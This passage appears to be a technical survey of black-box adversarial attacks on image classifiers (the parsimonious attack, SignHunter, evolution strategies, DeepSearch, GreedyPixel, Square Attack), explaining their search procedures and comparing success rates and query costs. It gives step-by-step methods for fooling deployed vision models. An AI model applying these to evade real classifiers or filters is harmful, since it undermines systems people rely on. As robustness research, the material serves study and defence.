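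There is nothing exotic about this classifier. The cross-entropy loss rises slowly while the classifier is confident and faster once it is in doubt, so two pixels that both hurt the classifier when raised will reinforce each other. (If one pixel has to go up and the other down, the same kind of classifier does satisfy the inequality.)

Moon and colleagues extend the one-third guarantee to functions that are only nearly submodular. They use an existing measure, the submodularity index $\lambda$. Take any two elements and any set already chosen, add up the two separate gains, and subtract the gain from adding both at once. The index is the lowest value this can take, and it is zero for a submodular function. In the example, it is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2.00, or about −0.87. If *C* is the best set and *S* is the set that the search ends with, then

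$$2F(S) + F(V \setminus S) \ge F(C) + \xi\lambda$$

where $\xi$ is a count that depends on how much *S* and *C* overlap. With $\lambda$ at zero, either *S* or its complement must reach a third of the best value, so the attacker tries both and keeps the better one. A negative $\lambda$ weakens the guarantee by an amount proportional to $\xi$.

$\xi$ gets large quickly. Suppose there are 192 elements, as on the coarsest grid that the attack uses, and that *S* and *C* contain 96 each and have 48 in common. Then $\xi$ is 9,168, and an index of only −0.001 subtracts about 9.2 from the best value. A loss of 9.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.0001 for the correct class, so the theorem may guarantee nothing. It helps explain why a greedy search might work, but it doesn't guarantee success on any particular network.

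A small experiment by Moon and colleagues is more convincing. On 100 random CIFAR-10 images, they compared the final loss reached by greedy insertion, the full search with removals, and white-box PGD. Greedy insertion generally came close to PGD's final loss, and the full search slightly exceeded it. On that network at least, interactions between pixels hindered greedy search no more than they hindered an attack with true gradients.

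### Adding and removing elements

The attack uses local search. The attacker adds elements to the set, always choosing the one that raises the loss most, until no addition raises it. The attacker then removes elements for as long as a removal raises the loss, and goes back to adding. When neither helps, the set is a local optimum, meaning that no single sign flip would improve it. This is true whether or not the function is submodular. Removals also let the attacker undo an early step that turned out badly, which SimBA can't do.

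Done naively, this is far too expensive. To add 96 of 192 elements, the attacker would measure 192 gains, pick the largest, measure the remaining 191 again, and so on, for a total of 13,872 queries. Moon and colleagues therefore use lazy greedy insertion, which Minoux introduced in 1978. It stores old gains in a max-heap, a data structure that keeps the largest number on top:

1. Measure the gain of every element outside the set and put them all in the heap.
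2. Take the top element off and measure its gain again, since the set may have changed.
3. If the new gain is positive and at least as large as the next stored number, add the element to the set. If it is smaller than the next stored number, put the element back with its new gain.
4. Go back to step 2. Stop when the heap is empty, or when the top element's new gain is still the largest but is no longer positive.

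Suppose that four blocks of pixels have initial gains of 0.30, 0.20, 0.12 and −0.04. The attacker adds the first block, then measures the second again. Its gain is now 0.10, less than the 0.12 stored for the third, so it goes back into the heap. The attacker then measures the third again, finds a gain of 0.11, still above 0.10, and adds it without remeasuring the fourth. This saves little with four blocks, but it can avoid most of the repeat measurements when there are hundreds.

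The shortcut relies on submodularity, which means that gains can only shrink. An old gain is then an upper bound on the current one, so an element whose stored gain is below another element's current gain can't be the best choice. When gains can grow, the attacker may miss a good element. In the two-pixel example, the heap would still hold 0.57 for the second pixel after its real gain had risen to 1.43. The pass can also end before the attacker remeasures a block that had a negative gain but has since become useful.

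Lazy deletion works the same way for elements already in the set, using the gain from removing each one. To save queries, Moon and colleagues run one round of insertion and one of deletion before moving on to smaller blocks. Their attack may therefore not reach a local optimum, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

### Large blocks first

Even a lazy search can't begin with single pixels, because its first pass would take one query for every value in the image. Like Bandits with its tiles, the attack therefore treats neighbouring pixels alike, giving each block a single sign. After a round of insertion and deletion, the attacker splits each block into four smaller ones, which start with the old block's sign, and continues the search.

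On ImageNet, Moon and colleagues build the perturbation at 256 by 256 pixels, so that the blocks divide evenly, and stretch it to the 299 by 299 pixels that Inception v3 takes. They start with blocks 32 pixels wide. On CIFAR-10, they start with blocks 4 pixels wide, which gives the same 8 by 8 grid in each colour channel. For ImageNet the numbers grow as follows:

| Block width | Blocks in three colour channels |
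|---|---|
| 32 | 192 |
| 16 | 768 |
| 8 | 3,072 |
| 4 | 12,288 |
| 2 | 49,152 |
| 1 | 196,608 |

Each level takes at least one query per block. An attacker with 10,000 queries can finish the first three levels but not the fourth. In practice, the search can therefore reach only a tiny fraction of the corners, those whose signs are constant over fairly large squares. Most attacks end long before they reach this limit.

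The attacker would also have to measure every gain on a level before making the first change, which would take up to 3,072 queries at a block width of 8. Moon and colleagues therefore divide the blocks into mini-batches of 64 and run insertion and deletion on one batch at a time. The first change then comes after about 64 queries on every level. The drawback is that the attacker picks the best block in the batch rather than the best in the image.

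*GreedyPixel* rejects blocks on the grounds that searching over them can't guarantee the best perturbation. Its attack tries all eight sign combinations for the three colours of one pixel, then moves to the next. A full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, and the attack fooled an undefended network on every image with an average of 1,997 queries. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and at most 20,000 queries, it succeeded on only 60.0% of images against ResNet-50. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and 20,000 queries cover only 2,500 of them. The parsimonious attack reached 81.3% on Inception v3 with a tighter perturbation limit and half the queries. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but blocks clearly help a great deal on large images.

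### Results on ImageNet

Moon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 10,000 correctly classified images, with at most 10,000 queries for each. They compared their attack with NES and Bandits at three values of epsilon:

| Epsilon | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries | Average where NES also succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | 1,660 |
| | Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
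| | Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |
| 0.03 | NES | 74.8% | 2,049 | 1,200 | 2,049 |
| | Bandits | 91.3% | 1,382 | 520 | 774 |
| | Parsimonious | 95.9% | 1,129 | 420 | 537 |
| 0.01 | NES | 48.2% | 3,598 | 3,000 | 3,598 |
| | Bandits | 72.4% | 2,318 | 1,374 | 1,052 |
| | Parsimonious | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 | 852 |

The last column averages each attack's queries only over images that NES, the weakest of the three, also fooled, so that success on harder images doesn't count against the stronger attacks. At an epsilon of 0.05, the parsimonious attack averaged 376 queries on these images. If it fooled all of them, its other successes must have averaged roughly 2,200 queries, which raises its overall average to 722. But the column leaves out the hard images, and at an epsilon of 0.01 it covers fewer than half of all images.

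With the usual epsilon of 0.05, the parsimonious attack failed on 1.5% of images, compared with 5.1% for Bandits, and used 30% fewer queries on average. Its median of 237 queries is not much more than the 192 needed to measure every block on the coarsest grid once. A typical successful attack therefore ended while the blocks were still 32 pixels wide, or soon after.

As epsilon shrinks, the parsimonious attack's lead over Bandits in success rate grows from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points, but its saving in queries falls, from 38% to 19% on the images that NES also fooled. PGD still succeeded on 99.5% of images at the smallest epsilon, so nearly all the images that the parsimonious attack missed have adversarial examples. It is unclear from these figures whether the attack missed them because it ran out of queries or because it searched only the corners of the ball.

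For targeted attacks, Moon and colleagues used 1,000 images with randomly chosen target classes, an epsilon of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries. The parsimonious attack succeeded on 99.9% of images and averaged 7,485 queries, about ten times as many as in the untargeted test. NES succeeded on 99.7% but averaged 16,284 queries, and Bandits succeeded on 92.3% and averaged 26,421. The Bandits result is the least reliable, because its inventors had published no settings for targeted attacks, so Moon and colleagues had to tune it themselves and adjusted only two of its parameters.

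Moon et al. claim ease of tuning as one of the main advantages of their attack. NES and Bandits have learning rates and probe sizes, which they tuned again for the smaller values of epsilon. They describe the initial block width as the only such setting in their own attack, though one could also count the mini-batch size, which they fixed at 64. Widths of 32, 64 and 128 gave similar results, while the performance of Bandits varied more. The test was a little uneven, since it varied two of the Bandits settings by a factor of 100 and the block width only by a factor of 4. Still, a real attacker spends queries on every trial run, so an attack that works without much tuning is useful.

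### Results on networks trained to resist attacks

Moon and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images so that the network learns to resist them. They used 1,000 correctly classified images, an epsilon of 8/255 and up to 20,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average where NES also succeeded |
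|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (white-box) | 47.2% | 20 gradient steps | – |
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 520 |
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 247 |

Surprisingly, the parsimonious attack slightly outdid PGD without access to the model's gradients, which PGD uses. The margin is only eight images out of 1,000, and PGD with 20 steps is a weak white-box attack by later standards. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested what appears to be the same network with the same epsilon. The network labelled 87.14% of test images correctly before AutoAttack and 44.04% after it, so AutoAttack fooled it on about 49.5% of the images it had got right. An improved PGD that sets its own step size reached 48.6% alone. The parsimonious attack's success rate was therefore close to, but below, those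 of the strongest white-box attacks of the following year.

Its good showing on robust networks has held up. Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, compared several score-based attacks on 19 ImageNet networks, nearly all of them trained for robustness, with 5,000 images and an epsilon of 4/255. One rival was Square Attack, which places its squares freely instead of on a grid. After 1,000 iterations, the parsimonious attack was ahead of Square Attack on 16 networks, always by less than one percentage point, and level on one. (These success rates include images that the networks mislabelled before any attack, so the differences between attacks mean more than the rates themselves.)

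The result was very different on an undefended ResNet-50, where the parsimonious attack reached 72.0% and Square Attack 84.6%. The gap was already as wide after 100 iterations, at 33.9% against 47.6%. The parsimonious attack's slow start is probably part of the reason, since it uses its first 64 queries to measure gains, while Square Attack can keep a useful change at any query.

Later attacks mostly kept the corners and changed how they choose which pixels to flip together. One family recovers the signs by repeatedly halving the image. Oe and colleagues' attack also uses only plus and minus epsilon, but it replaces the square blocks with superpixels, compact patches of similar colour. After 1,000 iterations, it beat the best of the older attacks on all 19 networks, by 2.1 percentage points on average. Its search is also simpler, since it flips one patch at a time and keeps the flip unless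 the loss falls, with no heap of stored gains.

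## Flipping signs in halves and searching over tiles

The parsimonious attack measures a batch of blocks before it changes any of them. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) proposed SignHunter, a simpler attack that makes a decision after every query. It uses the same cross-entropy loss, which the attacker again tries to increase. It also starts by moving every value in the image by plus or minus the full epsilon.

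### All the signs, then halves, then quarters

The attacker gives each of the *d* values in the image a sign, for example plus for all of them, and queries the image with those changes. The search then runs as follows:

1. Flip every sign and query. If the loss is lower than the best so far, flip them all back.
2. Do the same with the first half of the list of values, then with the second half.
3. Go on to the quarters, the eighths and so on, down to single values. Stop as soon as an image fools the classifier.

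Suppose an image has only four values, and the loss has slopes of 4, 1, −2 and −2 with respect to them. If the loss is linear, the change in loss is epsilon times the sum of each slope multiplied by its sign:

| Step | Signs tried | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + + + + | 4 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 1 | |
| Flip all | − − − − | −4 − 1 + 2 + 2 = −1 | Flip back |
| Flip first half | − − + + | −4 − 1 − 2 − 2 = −9 | Flip back |
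| Flip second half | + + − − | 4 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 9 | Keep |

Three flips give the best signs. The sum is the directional derivative $q^\top g$, where *q* is the list of signs and *g* the gradient. It is the slope of the loss in the direction given by the signs. Like the linear program behind the parsimonious attack, the sum has a separate term for each value, so the best sign for one value doesn't depend on the others. Flipping a group raises the sum if the wrong signs in the group have more total slope than the right ones. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compare this to a majority vote in which steeper slopes have more weight.

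Flipping signs in groups helps even if the correct signs have no pattern. Suppose all slopes on an Inception v3 image have the same size and the starting signs are chosen at random. Testing all the larger groups and then 4,096 smaller ones takes 8,191 flips and leaves about 55% of the signs right. The same number of flips on single values would leave only 51.5% right, because most values would remain untested. Results should be better on real images, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes and SignHunter's groups are runs of consecutive values.

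The attacker doesn't need all the signs either, as Ilyas and colleagues' test with partly random signs suggested. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested networks for three datasets, setting the signs correctly for the 30% of values with the steepest slopes and guessing the rest. A single step in that direction fooled each network on about 70% of images.

### The guarantee against FGSM

If *d* is a power of two, a full pass takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + *d* = 2*d* − 1 flips, or 2*d* queries including the first image. By the end, the attacker has flipped each value on its own and so knows the sign of its slope. These signs are enough to build the same image as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step white-box attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly conclude that SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM after O(*d*) queries.

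The guarantee says nothing in favour of halving, because flipping the values one at a time needs only *d* + 1 queries. It also assumes that a difference between two losses is a good stand-in for the directional derivative:

$$q^\top g \approx \frac{L(x + \delta q) - L(x)}{\delta}$$

This is safe for a very small $\delta$, but SignHunter sets $\delta$ equal to epsilon so that every trial image is also a possible adversarial example. The proof therefore holds only if the loss is nearly linear out to the corners of the box, or at least ranks the trial images as a linear loss would. When pixels reinforce each other, as in the parsimonious attack's two-pixel example, the sign that looked best early in the pass may no longer be best at the end.

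The guarantee never applies in the ImageNet experiments, which allowed 10,000 queries, because 2*d* is 536,406. It is more relevant to CIFAR-10, where 2*d* is 6,144. Under an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, FGSM failed on 32% of images, while SignHunter failed on 21% and averaged 692 queries per success.

### Why a loss doesn't count wrong signs

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly took their motivation from a problem in coding theory. Suppose a service told the attacker how many of the signs were wrong. This number is the Hamming distance between the attacker's list and the correct one. Vinay A. Vaishampayan (2012), in *Query Matrices for Retrieving Binary Vectors Based on the Hamming Distance Oracle*, gives a lower bound on the number of queries *m* needed to find every possible list:

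$$m \ge \frac{d}{\log_2(d+1)}$$

The bound follows from counting. There are $2^d$ possible lists, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to *d*, so *m* answers can distinguish at most $(d+1)^m$ of them. For an Inception v3 image, the bound is about 14,900 queries, while estimating the full gradient one value at a time takes at least 268,204.

The loss doesn't give the attacker this count, because it mixes the number of wrong signs with the sizes of the slopes. In the four-value example, the starting signs have two errors and a sum of 1. The signs (−, +, −, −) have only one error, but their sum is also 1, since the error is on the steepest slope. An attacker who sees a sum of 1 can't tell which case it is. (The bound doesn't strictly apply to the loss either, since a loss isn't limited to *d* + 1 possible values.)

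Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to estimate the Hamming distance anyway, by sampling the sizes of some slopes. In a toy problem with 80 signs, an existing search method found them all in about 22 queries when every slope had the same size. With two different sizes, it took 51 queries and still got four signs wrong. SignHunter avoids this problem because it only compares two losses to see which is higher.

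### SignHunter's results in 2019

The main experiments used 1,000 images from each dataset and at most 10,000 queries per image. The comparison included ZO-SignSGD, which estimates the gradient and then keeps only its signs. Under L-infinity limits, the failure rates and average queries per success were:

| Dataset and epsilon | SignHunter | NES | Bandits | ZO-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 0%, 11 queries | 63%, 235 | 68%, 328 | 63%, 157 |
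| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 7%, 121 | 37%, 313 | 95%, 432 | 37%, 161 |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | 2%, 579 | 26%, 1,536 | 7%, 1,010 | 23%, 1,055 |

The Bandits result on CIFAR-10 is hard to believe. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) ran Bandits on a different undefended CIFAR-10 network with a tighter limit of 8/255, and it succeeded on 92.6% of images. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had tuned the rival attacks on an artificial loss function whose best values always lay on the boundary of the permitted region, where SignHunter searches. Those settings may have suited the real networks badly. On ImageNet, Bandits did about as well as it had in Moon and colleagues' tests, so that row is more trustworthy.

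SignHunter was weaker under L2 limits. It changes every value by the same amount, so an L2 limit of 5 on an Inception v3 image allows a change of only about 0.01 per value. Its failure rate on ImageNet rose to 23%, compared with 11% for Bandits, which can change important pixels more than others.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked networks from two public challenges that had been trained to resist attacks. With up to 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10. The best earlier black-box entries had reached 92.76% and 63.39%, but SignHunter had a large advantage because those entries relied on substitute models and never queried the target. The strongest white-box attacks on the two leaderboards in February 2019 are a better comparison. They reached 88.56% and 44.71%, and SignHunter, which had no access to gradients, came within three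 percentage points of both.

A third target was an ImageNet network trained on adversarial images made for other networks, a defence intended to stop attacks that transfer from substitute networks. The network mislabelled 26.7% of the test images before any attack, 40.6% after 20 SignHunter queries and 90.8% after 1,000.

### Gradient estimation or search over corners

Researchers disagree about what kind of attack this is. In the later conference version, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, O'Reilly and Al-Dujaili still describe it as gradient estimation based on signs instead of magnitudes. Andriushchenko and colleagues group it with the parsimonious attack as a discrete search over the corners of the L-infinity ball, and mention the gradient only as its motivation.

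The gradient description explains the theorem and also fits what happens after a full pass. The attacker starts another pass from the image found so far, much as PGD computes a new gradient after each step. In this pass, a value that has moved up by epsilon can only stay there or return to its original level, because the step is epsilon and moving it to the opposite limit would take twice that. Most trial images are therefore no longer at corners. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suspected that this was why the loss dipped whenever a new pass began on the MNIST challenge.

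The corner description is more accurate for the first pass, which covers every ImageNet attack within 10,000 queries. During that pass, the attacker compares the losses at two corners and keeps the better one. The formula for the directional derivative subtracts the same number from both losses and divides both by the same $\delta$, which can't change the comparison. The attacker also never takes a separate step along an estimated gradient, because the image that fools the classifier is one of the trial images.

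SignHunter compares corners that lie far apart, which affects how it copes with gradient masking. In its first pass, it therefore behaves like random search with a fixed order of proposals. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly left open whether searching the corners is enough to find adversarial examples, and how best to search them.

### Evolution on a fixed grid

SignHunter divides a flat list of values and ignores the image's two-dimensional layout. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) returned to square tiles, as in Bandits, and searched over them with evolution strategies, which keep a probability distribution over possible solutions, query samples from it, and shift it towards the samples that did well. The attack appears to use 50 tiles along each side, which with three colour channels leaves 7,500 numbers to choose instead of 268,203.

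Evolution strategies usually search over all real numbers, so Meunier and colleagues had to build in the L-infinity limit. In their continuous version, the perturbation is $\epsilon \tanh(\tau)$. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the search can change $\tau$ freely without breaking the limit. Their corner-only version gives each tile two numbers, *a* and *b*, and draws its sign at random:

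$$P(\text{plus}) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b}}$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, both signs are equally likely. If *a* exceeds *b* by 2, the chance of a plus is 88%. The evolution strategy adjusts *a* and *b*, so each sign gradually becomes less random.

The simplest strategy they used, the (1+1) evolution strategy, is random search with a step size that adjusts itself. The attacker adds random noise, scaled by the step size, to the current $\tau$. If the new $\tau$ is at least as good, the attacker switches to it and doubles the step size. Otherwise the attacker keeps the old $\tau$ and divides the step size by $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19. Four failures undo the doubling from one success, so the step size settles where about one trial in five succeeds.

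The noise comes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large jumps much more often than a normal distribution. This suits the problem because tanh reaches 1 only when $\tau$ is infinite, so the best solutions are far from zero. Switching to normal noise lowered the success rate with 50 tiles from 97.3% to 92.8%.

CMA-ES is more elaborate. It queries several candidates, moves the centre of its distribution towards the best ones, and stretches the distribution in directions that have worked. A cheaper diagonal version learns only a separate step size for each number. On Inception v3, with an epsilon of 0.05 and 50 tiles, the results were:

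| Attack | Success, any wrong label | Average queries | Median queries | Success, chosen label | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 702 | 222 | 100% | 7,184 |
| (1+1), continuous | 97.3% | 510 | 63 | 83.2% | 9,789 |
| CMA-ES, continuous | 99.2% | 630 | 259 | 100% | 6,662 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners only | 97.4% | 485 | 38 | 64.2% | 8,957 |

The very low medians reflect the networks' weakness to random tile patterns more than the strength of the evolution strategy. Meunier and colleagues found that a single random pattern of plus and minus epsilon on tiles often fools an ImageNet network. Drawing up to 10,000 random patterns, without using the scores to guide the draws, fooled Inception v3 on about 38% of images, and half of the successful attacks needed no more than five or six queries. An evolution strategy begins with much the same random draws, so it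 fools the easy images with almost no search, and the hard images are a better test of the search itself.

Meunier and colleagues attribute the corner-only version's lower success rate to its restricted search space, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the parsimonious attack also uses only corners and succeeded on every image in the targeted test. The random signs may contribute, since the same *a* and *b* can score well on one query and badly on the next.

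With up to 20,000 queries against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images and the parsimonious attack on 42%. Evolution strategies thus improved results mostly on undefended networks.

### DeepSearch: test the groups, then set them together

DeepSearch, by Zhang and colleagues, tests each value one at a time at the lowest and highest levels that the limit allows. It then sets all the tested values together, each to the level that was worse for the classifier. If the score is linear, this provably finds the worst image within the limit. For a real network, the attacker repeats the process from the new image. DeepSearch tests a whole batch against the same image, so it doesn't account for how the changes affect one another, whereas SignHunter's later tests include the flips it has already kept.

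DeepSearch saves queries by using the parsimonious attack's shrinking blocks and mini-batches. It also starts with every value at its lowest level, so each block needs only one new query.

On 1,000 ImageNet images with an epsilon of 8/255, DeepSearch succeeded on 99.3% with an average of 561 queries, compared with 98.3% and 660 queries for the parsimonious attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rates were almost equal, at 47.7% and 47.4%, but DeepSearch averaged 963 queries and the parsimonious attack 1,228. DeepSearch's median was 196 queries, so a typical successful attack ended after setting each of the 192 coarsest blocks once. Measuring each gain once, without a heap or removals, was apparently enough for most of the images on which either attack could succeed.

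Zhang and colleagues also report that DeepSearch's perturbations on ImageNet were less than half as large as the parsimonious attack's. This comparison is less fair because DeepSearch keeps querying after each success to shrink the perturbation, and the reported query counts leave those queries out. The parsimonious attack stops at its first success.

### GreedyPixel: one pixel at a time, in a borrowed order

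The attack in *GreedyPixel* tries all eight sign combinations on one pixel at a time. It can run out of queries long before it has covered a large image, so the order of the pixels matters. The attacker computes the gradient of the margin loss on a substitute model, adds up its absolute values over the three colours of each pixel, and starts with the pixel with the largest total. At each pixel, the attacker keeps the best combination only if it lowers the target's margin loss. Pixels not yet reached keep their original values, so the result usually isn't a corner of the box.

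Using a substitute model's order helps only modestly. On ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, the attack had a 60.0% success rate with a substitute's order and 54.9% with a random order. Using the target's own gradients to set the order gave 86.1%, so a substitute that resembled the target more closely could help much more. The attack also succeeded more often with a larger budget, reaching 99.9% with up to 400,000 queries and using about 23,000 on average.

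The paper states that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can lower the loss further. This would be true if pixels didn't interact, but they do, so only a pass that changes nothing would establish the claim.

With the extra queries, GreedyPixel finds perturbations that are hard to see. In a study, 30 participants judged 49 of 50 GreedyPixel examples from ImageNet indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 43 of 50 for GFCS, another attack that combines a substitute model with queries.

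## Square Attack under an L-infinity limit

Square Attack changes square patches at random places in the image, whereas the searches in the last two sections work through a fixed grid of blocks, a list of values or a planned order of pixels. The attacker picks a patch, moves all its values up or down together for each colour, and keeps the change if it lowers the margin loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed one version for L-infinity limits and another for L2 limits. In the L-infinity version, epsilon is the largest allowed change to any value, as in the parsimonious attack.

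### One run from start to finish

1. Give every column of the image a random sign for each colour, and move all the column's values of that colour up or down by epsilon. Query this striped image and note its loss. If the loss is negative, stop.
2. Look up the current side length *h* in a fixed schedule.
3. Choose a random position for a square of *h* by *h* pixels. Every position that fits inside the image is equally likely.
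4. Draw one random sign each for red, green and blue. Inside the square, add twice epsilon to every value of a colour with a plus, and subtract twice epsilon from every value of a colour with a minus.
5. Clip every value to within epsilon of its original level, and then to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Query the result. If its loss is lower than the current one, it becomes the current image. Otherwise discard it.
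7. Stop if the loss is negative or no queries remain. If not, go back to step 2.

On a 224 by 224 colour image, the striped start uses 672 random signs, one for each of the 224 columns in each of three colours, so each column gets one of eight possible colour shifts. Andriushchenko and colleagues note in a code comment that vertical stripes worked best for untargeted attacks. Some attacks succeed with the stripes alone, after one query. In the others, squares gradually replace the stripes.

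A square with a side of 50 pixels has 175 possible positions in each direction, or 30,625 in total. With eight sign combinations, that makes 245,000 possible proposals. The attack chooses uniformly among these positions, but it doesn't cover all pixels equally often. A pixel near the middle of the image lies inside 2,500 of the possible squares, while a corner pixel lies inside only one, so the edges tend to keep their stripes for a long time.

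The attacker never uses the scores to choose the position or signs of the next square. It carries forward only the current image and its loss. Each iteration therefore needs only one query, and the attacker can use a good square immediately.

### Why the attacker adds twice epsilon

Let $x_i$ be the original level of one value, $\hat{x}_i$ its current level, and $\rho$ the amount added, either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$. Before the final clip to the range from 0 to 1, the new level is

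$$\hat{x}_i^{\text{new}} = \min\big(\max(\hat{x}_i + \rho,\; x_i - \epsilon),\; x_i + \epsilon\big)$$

The current level is never more than epsilon below the original. Adding twice epsilon therefore always takes it to $x_i + \epsilon$ or beyond, and clipping brings it back to exactly $x_i + \epsilon$. Subtracting works the same way in the other direction. The result depends only on the new sign, whatever the value's history. Here are three values that receive a plus when epsilon is 0.1:

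| Original | Current | After adding 0.2 | After the epsilon limit | After the 0 to 1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The top-row value moves from below its original level to above it. The middle-row value was already above its original level and doesn't change. Both end up exactly epsilon from their original levels, so the image stays at a vertex.

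The bottom row is an exception because a value of 0.95 can't rise by 0.1. It stops at 1.00, only 0.05 above where it started. A later minus still works normally, because 1.00 − 0.2 is 0.80, which clipping raises to 0.85, its lower limit. In a pure white area, a plus can't raise any value above its original, so it can only restore values that an earlier minus lowered.

In Square Attack, a later square can cover all or part of an earlier one and reverse its signs without increasing the L-infinity norm. SimBA has no equivalent of this reset because it never returns to a direction. Overlapping squares also leave L-shapes, strips and other outlines, so the final pattern need not look like a set of squares. The only permanent restriction is that the attacker never accepts a square that makes the loss worse, even if reversing that area would help several steps later.

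### A four-by-four example

This example uses a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels, so the perturbation has only one sign per pixel, and squares 2 pixels wide. The loss values are invented. The original image has a loss of 0.30.

```
stripes      square A      square B      square C
             (plus)        (minus)       (minus)

+ - + -      + - + -       + - + -       + - + -
+ - + -      + + + -       + + + -       + + + -
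+ - + -      + + + -       + + - -       - - + -
+ - + -      + - + -       + - - -       - - + -

0.22         0.15          0.19          -0.02
start        keep          discard       keep, stop
```

Square A covers the middle of the image and has a plus sign, so its left half changes from down to up. Its right half was already up and stays the same. The loss falls from 0.22 to 0.15, so the attacker keeps the square.

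Square B puts a minus in the bottom right corner. The loss would rise to 0.19, so the attacker discards the square and the image returns to its state after square A. The attacker learns from this query only that this square doesn't help now.

Square C makes the perturbation negative in the bottom left corner, which reverses one pixel that square A had raised. The loss falls below zero, so the attack succeeds after four queries, including the one for the stripes.

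### How the squares shrink

The attacker sets one number in advance, the initial fraction *p* of the image's pixels that a square covers. The square's side length is $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$ rounded to the nearest whole number, where *w* is the image's width in pixels. If *p* is 0.05 and *w* is 224, then √0.05 × 224 ≈ 50.1, so the attack starts with squares of 50 by 50 pixels.

The fraction halves at fixed points in the run. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the halvings come at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Halving the area divides the side by about 1.41:

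| Iterations | Fraction of pixels | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 11 to 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 51 to 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 201 to 1,000 | 0.625% | 18 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.313% | 13 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 0.156% | 9 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | 0.078% | 6 |
| 6,001 to 8,000 | 0.039% | 4 |
| From 8,001 | 0.020% | 3 |

A square 50 pixels wide covers 7,500 colour values. On the striped image, about half of them already have the sign the square would give them, so a typical early proposal changes roughly 3,750 values by twice epsilon. A square 3 pixels wide covers only 27 values. The attack therefore begins with large changes and ends with small corrections. The parsimonious attack does the same by splitting its blocks, but in Square Attack the attacker doesn't have to finish one size before moving to the next.

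The halving points scale with the query limit. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein) lists them as 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the limit. With 5,000 queries, the squares shrink at iterations 5, 25, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000.

At iteration 500, an attack with a limit of 10,000 queries uses squares 18 pixels wide, while one with a limit of 1,000 uses squares 6 pixels wide. The success rate after the first 1,000 queries of a longer run is therefore not the same as the success rate of an attack planned for 1,000 queries.

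### Sensitivity to the settings and the random seed

Andriushchenko and colleagues claim that the attack is robust to the choice of its settings. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, reran the attack independently on 1,000 ImageNet images with an epsilon of 0.05 and moved the halving points around. These are the average query counts for three versions, each with nine halvings:

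| Halvings at iterations | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 | 218 | 78 | 32 |
| 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 | 272 | 92 | 34 |
| 5, 40, 150, 400, 800, 1,600, 2,500, 4,500, 8,000 | 236 | 74 | 31 |

With every version Wang used, the failure rate was 0.3 or 0.4% on Inception v3 and zero on the other two networks. Shrinking the squares early, as in the middle row, took 25% more queries on Inception v3 and 18% more on ResNet-50. Compared with the original, the version in the bottom row saved fewer than four queries on ResNet-50 and fewer than two on VGG-16 but needed 18 more on Inception v3, so Wang's view that it is slightly more efficient is doubtful. The later halvings affect only the harder images. Attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 78 queries, so at least half ended within about 156, while the squares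 were still at least 25 pixels wide.

Wang also tried placing several squares in each iteration, by analogy with training a network on batches of images. The attack then needed more queries, and its success rate did not clearly rise on any network. On ResNet-50, the average rose to 84 queries with two squares, 102 with four and 194 with sixteen. This is probably because the attacker has to accept or reject all the squares together, so one harmful square can make the attacker reject a helpful one.

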